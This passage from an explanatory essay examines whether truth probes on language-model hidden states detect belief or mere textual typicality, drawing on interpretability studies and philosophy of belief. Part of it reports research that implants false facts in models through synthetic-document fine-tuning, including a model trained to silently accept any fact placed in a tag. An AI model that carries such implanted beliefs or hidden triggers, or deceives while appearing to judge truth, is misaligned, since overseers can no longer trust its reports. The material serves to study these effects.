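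Their first experiment changed only the text. It used a logistic regression probe on LLaMA-2 7B, trained on hypotheses without premises. For hypotheses that followed from the premise, the probe gave an average probability of 0.75 when the text described the premise as correct and 0.61 when it described the premise as incorrect. For hypotheses that contradicted the premise, the averages were 0.25 and 0.39. So the probe's output depended on the context in a mostly sensible way.

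It also depended on text that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random letters or with an unrelated sentence, and expressed the change in the probe's output as a multiple of the change that the real premise caused. For the same probe, these multiples averaged 0.89 for random letters and 0.85 for unrelated sentences. Training a probe on text with premises lowered them to 0.43 and 0.56. The averages may overstate the problem, because a hypothesis that the real premise barely affected can produce a very large multiple. (The published figures leave out the most extreme values.)

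Random letters can make the next sentence more or less expected without changing whether it is true, so a probe that partly follows typicality would behave like this. But the model itself may be easy to distract. Its own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" had multiples of 0.96 and 0.90, no better than the probe's. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to the models.

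A second dataset, of picture captions, produced an odder result. One probe trained without premises gave entailed hypotheses an average score of 0.67 when the text called the caption correct and 0.75 when it called the caption incorrect. Some of these hypotheses contain wording that gives away the label, and Schouten and colleagues suspect this affected the probe.

Their second experiment intervened on the premise. In LLaMA-2 13B, they shifted the hidden states of premises that the text called correct backwards along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14, then used the same direction to score the hypothesis. The probability of entailed hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted ones rose. This goes beyond the result from Marks and Tegmark, because the shift affected how the model represented a different sentence. All shifts had the same length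 this time, and the logistic regression directions still had a smaller effect than the difference-of-means directions, so shift length doesn't fully explain their weakness.

The probabilities of the two kinds of hypothesis changed in opposite directions, so the model did not merely copy the premise's position along the direction to the hypothesis, which would have made both kinds less probable. But damage to the premise could still explain the changes. Entailed hypotheses start with a high probability and contradicted ones with a low probability, so if the model lost the premise, both would move back towards the middle, as they did here. A shift of the same length in a random direction would distinguish such damage from an effect specific to the truth direction. If it changed the probabilities as much, the truth direction would have no special role.

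### The same shift can change two judgements

Even a strong causal effect doesn't identify what a direction represents. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world, so their plausibility direction is a kind of truth direction. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false.

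The models confused validity and plausibility. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it correctly classified every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this bias as the average loss of accuracy when validity and plausibility conflict. For this model, the loss was 0.348 without written reasoning and 0.096 with step-by-step reasoning.

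They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each property, using the model's own answers as labels, and added or subtracted it to try to reverse each answer. In late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, each direction reversed nearly all answers to its own question. Each direction also worked on the other question. In nine of the ten models, swapping the directions reversed more than 75% of answers in at least one layer, and in the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

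This is less surprising given how similar the two directions are. In the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues describe in most detail, the cosine similarity between the plausibility and validity directions was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding the plausibility direction therefore also moves the hidden state along the validity direction, by roughly half to two-thirds of the length of the shift. The directions for two control tasks, one about harmful requests and one about broader and narrower categories, had cosine similarities with the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13.

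Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the bias was larger when validity and plausibility were more similar (coefficient 0.557, *p* = 0.017). An intervention supports this link. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the difference between the average hidden states for the two tasks, which cut the bias of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072 and left its accuracy at about 82%. They chose the layer by its results, so the size of the improvement may be partly luck. Similarity can't be the only factor, because step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias without significantly changing the similarity.

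Someone who tested only the plausibility direction on true/false questions would have found a nearly perfect causal effect and might have concluded that the direction represents only truth. The two directions could share a general sense that a claim is acceptable, or a tendency to give an approving answer, since "true" and "valid" are both approving words and the labels of the control tasks aren't approving in the same way. One could test this by asking the model whether a statement is *false*. A direction for truth should then move the answer towards "no", and a direction for approval should move it towards "yes".

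### Several directions that change answers

Directions other than the truth direction can also change answers about facts. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions. The search rewarded directions if adding them made the model answer "Yes" to false statements and erasing them made it answer "No" to true ones. It penalised changes to the model's responses to unrelated instructions. They also tested random mixtures of the directions in each set.

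Erasing such a direction changed the answer 100% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, whether the set had one direction or five. The rate stayed above 90% in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B. It was less stable in smaller models, and in Gemma-2-2B it fell from 100% with one direction to 27.1% with five.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a single difference-of-means direction captures only part of how these models represent truth. In Gemma-2-9B, only one direction in each set overlapped with it (a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23), and the others had similarities of around 10⁻⁹. Random directions in a space of this size would typically have similarities of about 0.02, so the search procedure probably forced the others to be zero, in which case the lack of overlap isn't a finding about the model.

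Erasing one of the five directions changed the model's answers, although the other four should still have been available if all five held copies of the same truth signal. Perhaps the model needs all five, or perhaps erasing any of them pushes it towards "No" whatever the statement is, which is something the search rewarded. Yu and colleagues don't report results for random directions, and it would also help to ask the model whether statements are false. Without those tests, the result is better evidence that many shifts can change an answer than that the model ordinarily uses all of these directions to judge truth.

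### Why mistakes are informative

Intervening on a signal tests whether the model uses it. To find out what the signal tracks, researchers can look at cases where the model is wrong, because a detector of the model's beliefs should be wrong in those cases too.

A model's ordinary mistakes are not ideal for this test because models often err where many people have erred, so the false answer is also expected text. Researchers can instead create the mistake by training the model on documents that assert a falsehood, but this also makes the falsehood more expected. A useful control would be to train another copy on documents that repeat the claim just as often but call it false. The table gives the predicted verdicts on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), assuming each copy learns what its documents assert.

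| What the probe detects | After documents that assert the claim | After documents that deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | False | False |
| Whether the model takes it to be true | True | False |
| Whether the wording is familiar | True | True |

### Models trained on false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the most effective of 20 tried. The second edited the model's weights directly to replace one association with another. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

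They trained a logistic regression probe on general-knowledge questions in each edited model, then tested it on answers about the implanted fact. Their strict criterion required the probe to score the false version as true and the original, correct version as false. Probes met it most of the time, whether the fact was implanted by prompting or by document training, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A probe that tracked actual truth would have kept scoring the correct version as true, so these probes track something that the implanting changed.

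In the prompted models, the probe is probably not detecting a settled belief. These models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while the document-trained models usually defended it. A probe can therefore score a claim as true because the context states it. In the role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, prompts hardly changed the scores, perhaps because they assigned a character instead of arguing for a particular fact.

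In a second test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. The false facts varied in how plausible they were before training. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted truths are an important control because, without them, a probe could do well by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

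| Kind of falsehood | Example | Did the probe still detect it after document training? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, it missed all of them |
| Event the model could have read about | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | It missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
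| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probe failed mainly where the model had little or no earlier knowledge to overcome. It still detected a difference where training had to replace something the model already knew well. Slocum and colleagues warn that this difference need not mean the model still partly disbelieved the claim. When they broke the probe down into simpler features, one feature responded to how normal a text was, including how statistically typical it was. The synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. The probe may therefore have recognised the implanted falsehoods partly by the tone of the training documents.

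Training can leave other traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes models trained on five false facts, including those about cakes and Roman concrete. Steps to reduce these traces also affected how strongly the models accepted the false facts, so removing the confound may change the belief researchers want to measure.

The standard probe's results have the opposite problem, because greater familiarity could make an implanted falsehood look true. Comparing surprisal before and after training would be a useful check, as it would for the character training by Sturgeon and colleagues. If probe scores reversed even for facts whose false version was still more surprising than the true one after training, that would be especially good evidence against the familiarity explanation.

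### Does the model still recognise other falsehoods?

Training on a falsehood might weaken a model's general ability to tell true from false, in which case a probe would score the falsehood as true for the wrong reason. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether the change is specific to the implanted fact. They used the Jacobian lens, which, unlike a truth probe, needs no labelled statements. It translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into the words that state would make more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared.

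The original Qwen3-8B produced a strong falsity signal when its prompt contained a false fact. Models trained on documents about one false fact no longer produced it for that fact, but still did for false facts outside their training. A general loss of the ability to recognise falsehoods can't explain this pattern. The training did cause some general damage, though, since these models became worse at telling real places and companies from invented ones.

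When a model would not have gone along with the false fact, Sutradhar and Roger measured the signal on a response written by another model. That response may have been unusual for the model reading it, which could have added to the signal. They found similar results when the models read only the prompt, so the borrowed responses are probably not the main cause. Familiarity is harder to rule out, because only the fact in the training documents had become expected text. Testing true but surprising facts would help. If "Snow has fallen in the Sahara" also brought up words like "false", the lens would be detecting surprise, at least in part.

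Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact, so that the model would accept any new fact placed in the tag. On simple questions about new false facts, it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in 86% of responses, compared with 9% for the original model. Using the lens, they found almost no sign that the trained model represented the tagged facts as false. Yet the model gave up these facts under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact did. A model can therefore lack a falsity signal and still accept the claim only rather shallowly.

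## What must hold before a decodable signal counts as a belief?

If a model accepts a claim but gives it up when challenged, whether it ever believed the claim depends partly on what a belief is. Most philosophical accounts require more than an internal state from which somebody else could work out what is true, but they differ on what else is needed. Typicality is a useful test of these accounts. A good account should not count a state as a belief that a text is true if the state registers only how expected the text is.

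### Why information is not enough

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of representation on this idea and defined it strictly. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise his definition. A state *s* carries the information that *p* if and only if, given certain background conditions,

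P(*p* | *s*) = 1.

By this definition, nothing can carry the information that *p* when *p* is false. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske proposed that a state represents *p* if it carried the information that *p* at the end of the period in which the subject learned to use that state. If the same state later occurs when *p* is false, it is a misrepresentation. A language model's training text contains many falsehoods, so its hidden states probably never carried information in this strict sense.

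Other philosophers require only that the state make *p* more probable, which is very easy to satisfy. In the invented collection of 1,000 statements, half of all statements are true, but 80% of the typical ones are. A hidden state that encodes only typicality therefore carries 0.28 bits of information about truth.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that almost everything is correlated with everything else in some way. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Mutual information is also symmetric. If a hidden state carries information about where Zagreb is, then Zagreb's location carries just as much information about the hidden state, yet nobody thinks the location represents the hidden state.

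Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two principles that theories of mental content rely on. Information principles determine what a state represents by what it correlates with, and use principles determine it by what the state causes. Probing relies on information principles. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two, because information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

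### What brain scans showed about decoding

Neuroscientists had a similar debate before anyone built a truth probe. They train classifiers on patterns of brain activity, for example to tell which of two images a person is looking at. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that successful decoding is strong evidence about what the activity represents.

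One argument for using linear classifiers to study the brain starts from the premise that if one part of the brain represents something, other parts must be able to read it. A linear classifier only adds up weighted signals, and a single neuron could do roughly the same. So if a linear classifier can extract some information, the brain can probably extract it too. People give much the same reason for preferring linear truth probes.

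Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. The clearest examples come from vision, where other methods had already established what some areas do. Most cells in area V5 respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one brain-scanning study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. The higher accuracy in V1 seems to come from a bias in how it responds to different directions, which has little to do with how the brain encodes motion.

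A failure to decode information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that certain brain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but a classifier trained on brain scans of the same areas could not identify the face.

Ritchie and colleagues consider a classifier's output better evidence if it also predicts what people do, but still insufficient, because brain activity can correlate with the information that drives behaviour without driving the behaviour itself. They would be more convinced by a psychologically plausible account of how the observer uses the activity pattern. For example, a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts that people take longer to categorise an image when its activity pattern lies close to the boundary between categories, and experiments have confirmed this. A comparable test for truth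 probes would be whether a model is least sure about the statements closest to the probe's cut-off, although surprisal might predict that too.

*Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* raises four conceptual challenges to the same inference that *Decoding the Brain* doubts. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding can thus succeed even if the system uses a different scheme from the one the researcher is looking for, as long as one maps systematically onto the other. Typicality maps onto truth less neatly than decimal numbers map onto binary ones, but on a set of ordinary facts the mapping may be good enough for decoding to succeed.

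Language models are easier to study than brains because researchers can read every activation exactly and change it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board. Probes on its hidden states identified whether each square was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. In principle, the probes could have learned the rules and worked out the board from a record of the moves, even if the model had not. But when researchers changed the hidden states to indicate a different piece on a square, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Only particular moves suit each altered board, so this is more specific evidence than a model's answer changing from "true" to "false".

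### Changing one property and nothing else

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the states must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition.

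A signal that the model uses can help explain why the model succeeds. If the signal can also misrepresent the input, it can help explain why the model fails. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb, but this makes sense only if a hidden state can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

A successful probe shows that the hidden states carry information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can alter a hidden state so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties give nearly the same output as before. If the model uses the information, its performance should then get worse in the expected way. For example, if the property is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the probabilities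 the model assigns to "is" and "are" should move closer together. A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had changed something else. To test for misrepresentation, researchers can move a hidden state that encodes the wrong label towards the correct one, again without changing other properties, and check whether the model's performance improves.

For truth probes, the hard part is to leave the other properties unchanged. Suppose that *r* is a truth direction, and that *t* contains the weights of a linear probe that predicts the surprisal of the text so far from the same hidden state. Adding α*r* to the hidden state changes the predicted surprisal by

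α(*t* · *r*).

Unless this is close to 0, the intervention changes the model's record of typicality along with any truth signal, and either could be what changes the answer. One can remove the overlap by using

*r*′ = *r* − (*t̂* · *r*)*t̂*

instead, where *t̂* is *t* scaled to length 1. If the cosine similarity between *r* and *t* is 0.6, then *r*′ is 80% as long as *r*. Suppose *r*′, stretched back to the original length, still changes the answers. The kind of typicality that this probe measures can't then be the reason.

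A single surprisal probe may miss other ways the model encodes typicality, so Harding recommends training several probes for each property. She also suggests running the experiment on inputs where two usually correlated properties don't correlate. Negated statements are an obvious choice for separating truth from typicality.

This control concerns only the text the model has already processed. The intervention may change which words the model predicts next, and it should if the model uses truth to make those predictions.

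### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman disagrees with Harding about misrepresentation and proposes that a state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt it.

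Yetman does not require that a representation be able to misrepresent, because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone who drives only on highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all other streets. If neither accuracy nor error explains an outcome by itself, the possibility of error seems unnecessary as a condition. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can never misrepresent, since one can only know what is true.

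The map examples show that an error doesn't have to cause a failure, but the highway driver's map still misrepresents the other streets. The argument from knowledge seems weak. When someone knows that a shop is open, the same internal state would have been a false belief if the shop had closed early. So it is the kind of state that can be wrong, even when it counts as knowledge.

Herrmann and Levinstein also leave misrepresentation off their list, but they do so because they consider it redundant. If a model can tag statements as true, it can tag a false one that way. They agree with Harding that a belief-like state can be mistaken, and differ only over whether to list this separately.

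A typicality signal may well meet all four of Yetman's conditions as a representation of typicality. To represent truth, it would also have to enable robust behaviour related to truth. A small model that answers "true" whenever a statement looks typical would do well on ordinary facts, but inserting "not" would ruin its performance, so its behaviour wouldn't be robust.

### Four standards for belief

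A system can represent many things it has no beliefs about, so conditions for representation in general can't settle what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards specifically for belief. A representation can meet these standards to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief. The standards are meant to pick out representations that play the part of a belief inside the model and that people can use to understand the model.

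**Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly correct about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and true beliefs do this better than false ones. The representation need not be accurate on every topic. When we try to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we start by assuming they are right about whether it is raining, without assuming anything about their views on monetary policy.

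Accuracy isn't enough for a decodable signal to count as a belief. Nobody can confidently label statements such as "Humans have free will", so accuracy can be measured only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists.

The representation should be **coherent**, with compatible verdicts for logically related statements and the same verdict for two phrasings of the same content. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict. The representation should also apply to combinations of statements, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them.

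Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring a decodable signal to be coherent before it counts as a belief. Standard theories of rational belief require degrees of belief to follow the laws of probability. A measurement that changes with superficial wording is unreliable. And if a model seemed to accept "Seven is larger than two" but reject "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we could not say what it believed.

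An advantage of coherence is that we can test it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it can't be both even and odd. Still, coherence isn't sufficient either, because CCS, which relies on it, picked out the word "not" instead of truth. A signal that tracks what is true in a consistent imaginary world would also be coherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein also mention the property of being believed by most Westerners, though a thorough test might rule it out. Suppose one person in a group of three accepts both *A* and *B*, another accepts only *A*, and the third accepts only *B*. Two of the three accept *A* and two accept *B*, but two reject "*A* and *B*". A test that uses only negation would miss this inconsistency.

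**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Having to reverse the direction for some topics would count as using a different method. Uniformity matters mainly because researchers want to find out what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves, and a probe trained on settled questions helps only if the model encodes open questions in the same way.

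Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. They also expect the uniformity standard to become easier to meet as methods improve. For instance, if truth appeared at later layers for more complex sentences, a method that could predict the right layer would still count as uniform.

The model should **use** the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine what it writes. This is harder to test for belief than for grammar. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model write "is" instead of "are", but the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both perform better with true beliefs, but they write different things.

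In one of their imagined tests, researchers ask a model for advice instead of asking it directly about truth. Someone wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researchers shift the model's hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the original representation as a belief.

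### How typicality does on each condition

We can now apply all of these conditions to a signal that registers only how expected a text is.

| Condition | Does a pure typicality signal meet it? |
|---|---|
| Carries information about truth | Yes, if true statements tend to be more expected than false ones |
| Could misrepresent truth | Yes, if one reads it as a truth signal, since it would then be wrong about snow in the Sahara |
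| Accuracy | On ordinary facts, but not on negated or surprising ones |
| Coherence | No |
| Uniformity | Probably, although its relation to truth changes |
| Use in predicting text | Yes |
| Use as a belief, with typicality held constant | No |

The coherence condition most clearly excludes a signal that only tracks how well words fit together. If we treat the signal as a degree of belief, its values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. But adding "not" does little to change how well the words fit. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, "The city of Zagreb is in Croatia" might get 0.9 and its negation 0.7, for a sum of 1.6, while "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" might get 0.1 and its negation 0.2, for a sum of 0.3.

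The word "or" provides another test. "The city of Zagreb is in Croatia or Slovenia" is at least as likely to be true as "The city of Zagreb is in Croatia". Yet the longer sentence has the lower text probability, because a text can't be more probable than its own beginning. With "and", the longer sentence's lower probability happens to agree with logic, because two claims are never more likely to both be true than either is alone. A coherence test that used only "and" could therefore make summed surprisal look better than it is.

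If a signal's errors follow the wording, for example because it is stronger for the more familiar of two paraphrases, that counts against calling it a belief. The signal doesn't have to be perfectly coherent, since people's beliefs aren't either.

Accuracy can also rule out a signal that tracks typicality, but only if the test includes true statements that are atypical, such as negated facts or surprising truths. A capable model should have true beliefs about which countries Zagreb is not in, so it is fair to test it on negated facts.

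Uniformity across topics does little to distinguish a truth signal from a typicality signal. Every text has a surprisal, so a model may well represent surprisal the same way whatever the topic. A typicality signal could even be more uniform than a truth signal. Typicality's relation to truth reverses on many negated statements, but a researcher who varied only the topic wouldn't notice.

Use is the condition people are most likely to apply too loosely. Tracking how unusual the text has been helps a model predict text, so showing that the model uses a signal somehow doesn't rule out that the signal is typicality. The model must use the signal "in a role appropriate for belief". One could check this by extending the umbrella test with the sentence "A newspaper does not keep people dry". If researchers shift the model's hidden state for this sentence towards falsity, the model should become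 more likely to recommend a newspaper, whereas if they only weaken the association between newspapers and keeping dry, it should become less likely to.

Coherence, tested with negation and paraphrases, and use, tested with Harding's control, are therefore the conditions that exclude a pure typicality signal. Accuracy helps if the test includes unexpected true statements. A signal that meets all three conditions could still track what a story or conversation treats as true, rather than what the model believes. Such content can be coherent, and a model certainly uses it to decide what to write next.

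### Belief without an inner signal

Some philosophers would start with behaviour rather than the model's internals. Donald Davidson asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. His answer relied on a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes from the start that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and coherent. Without that assumption, the interpreter could never connect the stranger's words to the world. David Lewis posed a similar problem but gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person, including what happens in the brain. Chalmers notes that Lewis's version, unlike Davidson's, leaves room for evidence from internal mechanisms.

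Herrmann and Levinstein connect their standard of accuracy to Davidson's principle of charity. Lewis's version of charity instead tells us to attribute the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. If a model's training data repeated a thousand times that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, Lewis's interpreter might well attribute that false belief to the model, while a test of accuracy would count the same verdict as a probe error. Herrmann and Levinstein find Lewis's approach philosophically appealing but impractical, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet.

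Behaviour can also reveal degrees of belief in people. One method asks someone to announce a probability *x* for a claim and pays them 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If their actual degree of belief is *q*, they expect to receive

*q*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*²),

which is highest when *x* = *q*. A person who wants money therefore does best by being honest. The method doesn't carry over to language models, because a model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

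In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal their beliefs, because the models did not plan far ahead or act in the world. This argument is much weaker now that models carry out long projects as agents, although their behaviour still depends heavily on the role a prompt gives them.

On many accounts, a belief is a pattern of dispositions. To believe that Zagreb is in Croatia is to be ready to say so, to look for it on the right part of a map, and to be surprised to hear that it is in Japan. On this view, no single internal signal has to mark the claim as true, so a failed probe is weak evidence against a belief, and a successful one is at best evidence for part of the pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have representations of the world, but that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, for which they found the evidence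 suggestive but inconclusive.

An experiment that Chalmers discusses shows how partial such a pattern can be. Researchers edited GPT-J, a model from 2021, so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which goes beyond repeating a phrase. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who thinks of beliefs as dispositions might say that the model came partway to believing that the tower is in Rome.

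Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgements. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, but they actively judge it to be so only occasionally. In a neural network, the standing belief would be in the weights and the active judgement in the activations. A truth probe takes hidden states as input, so it could at most detect the judgement a model makes as it reads a sentence. A model might have the standing belief but make no such judgement, for example if it is only checking the sentence's spelling.

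The other distinction is between attitudes. One can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or suppose that it will rain to think through the consequences. If a prompt says "Suppose that Zagreb is in Japan", a model might mark the claim as true and reason from it, which would be a supposition and not a belief. A probe that detects what a model currently treats as true may not distinguish the two. One would also have to check whether the model stops relying on the claim when the supposition ends.

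Despite these difficulties, Chalmers thinks it should be possible to make progress on reading such attitudes from AI systems. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence over time. Truth probes are far from this, because researchers need to know the right answers to train them, and they don't detect goals.

Anyone who objects to attributing minds to machines can treat the entries in such a log as "generalised" attitudes, in the sense that a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. This sets aside whether belief requires consciousness, but saying that a model has a belief then means little more than that it has an internal state that guides its behaviour and can be right or wrong.

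### Does predicting text leave room for belief?

Some sceptics think that language models can't have beliefs even in principle. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein again reply that a training goal doesn't determine how a model achieves it.

Yetman distinguishes two things that people can mean when they claim that models only stitch together sequences of words from their training data. The first is that a model's task is to produce probable text, which is true but leaves open how the model does it. The second is that the model works like a look-up table, which stores inputs with suitable outputs. If so, there would be little reason to expect representations, let alone beliefs. But a pure look-up table can't deal with inputs it doesn't contain, so one can test the second claim by giving the model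 new inputs.

Two early studies tested models on cases they were unlikely to have seen in training. In one, researchers trained a version of Othello-GPT on data that left out a quarter of all possible games. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99% for the best version trained without the gap. In the other, researchers gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the colour space, so that every code had the wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have seen these pairs before, but it scored 36%. When the researchers paired codes and names at random, it scored 13%.

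These results are good evidence that the models don't use simple look-up tables, at least for these tasks. Some sceptics suggest that models instead retrieve stored patterns that resemble the input. Yetman replies that sorting new inputs by their features requires representing those features, so this suggestion describes one way representations might work.

None of this shows that models have beliefs, and Yetman takes no position on whether they do. It also doesn't favour truth over typicality as an explanation of a probe's score. Keeping track of truth can help a model predict text, but keeping track of what people usually write can help more directly. The sceptics are wrong to rule out belief because of the training goal alone, but that goal is a good reason to take typicality seriously.

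### From belief to knowledge

To know that a statement is false, a model would have to believe that it is false, not merely lack the belief that it is true. Someone who has never heard of Zagreb neither believes nor disbelieves that it is in Japan. A low score from a truth probe could mean either that the model rejects the statement or that it has no view, as the confident scores for invented cities and drugs showed. Checking that the negation gets a high score would help, but only if the probe handles negation well.

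The statement must also be false, and nothing inside the model can guarantee that. In most experiments with truth probes, the evidence that it is false comes from the researchers who labelled the statements. A probe's output adds to that evidence only if the probe is already known to be reliable on similar questions.

Finally, most accounts of knowledge require that the belief be justified or produced by a reliable process. If a clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, someone who looks at it will form a true belief about the time, but only by luck. Similarly, if someone trains a model on forged documents without checking their claims, and one claim happens to be true, the model may come to believe it, but few philosophers would call this knowledge. If the claim is false, the belief might still be reasonable given the model's evidence, but it isn't knowledge.

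Typicality can also bear on reliability by serving as evidence for a belief. People sometimes reject a claim because they would have heard of it if it were true. Someone who has read a lot about Japan and has never come across a Japanese city called Zagreb has good reason to think there isn't one. A model might likewise use the unfamiliarity of a statement as evidence that it is false. The model would then have a belief about falsity based on typicality, which is different from a pure typicality signal that involves no belief about falsity.

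Whether such a belief counts as knowledge depends on how broadly one describes the process that produced it. A rule of rejecting unfamiliar claims about the locations of large cities may be right 95% of the time, but the broader rule of rejecting unfamiliar claims gives wrong answers about snow in the Sahara and many other topics. Philosophers call this the generality problem and disagree about how to choose the description. Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by testing nearby cases. If the model also rejects true but surprising statements about cities, it was probably lucky to be right about Zagreb.

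A probe's score alone therefore never justifies the claim that a model knows a statement is false. The score can help justify that claim if other evidence shows that the statement is false, that the model relies on the signal as it would on a belief, and that the signal is reliable for statements of this kind. If nobody has established whether the statement is false, and the probe has no record of success on similar questions, the score can at most help show that the model takes the statement to be false.
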